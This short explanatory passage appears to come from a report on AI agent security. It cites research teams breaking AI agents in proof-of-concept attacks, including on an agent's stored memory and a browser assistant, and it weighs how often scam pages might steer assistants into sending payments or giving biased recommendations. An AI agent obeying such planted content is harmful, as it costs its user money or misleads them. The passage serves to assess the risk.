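Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included an agent's stored memory and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The attacks were proofs of concept, and nothing was stolen.

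A person whose assistant sent $5,000 to a stranger would probably notice and complain, so the lack of a known case is some evidence that this is rare. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence for less noticeable harms, because a $3 charge for a software licence could pass as a normal expense, and someone who got a biased recommendation would have nothing to report. Card companies and PayPal could check whether any payments were made, because the scam pages name the accounts meant to receive the money.
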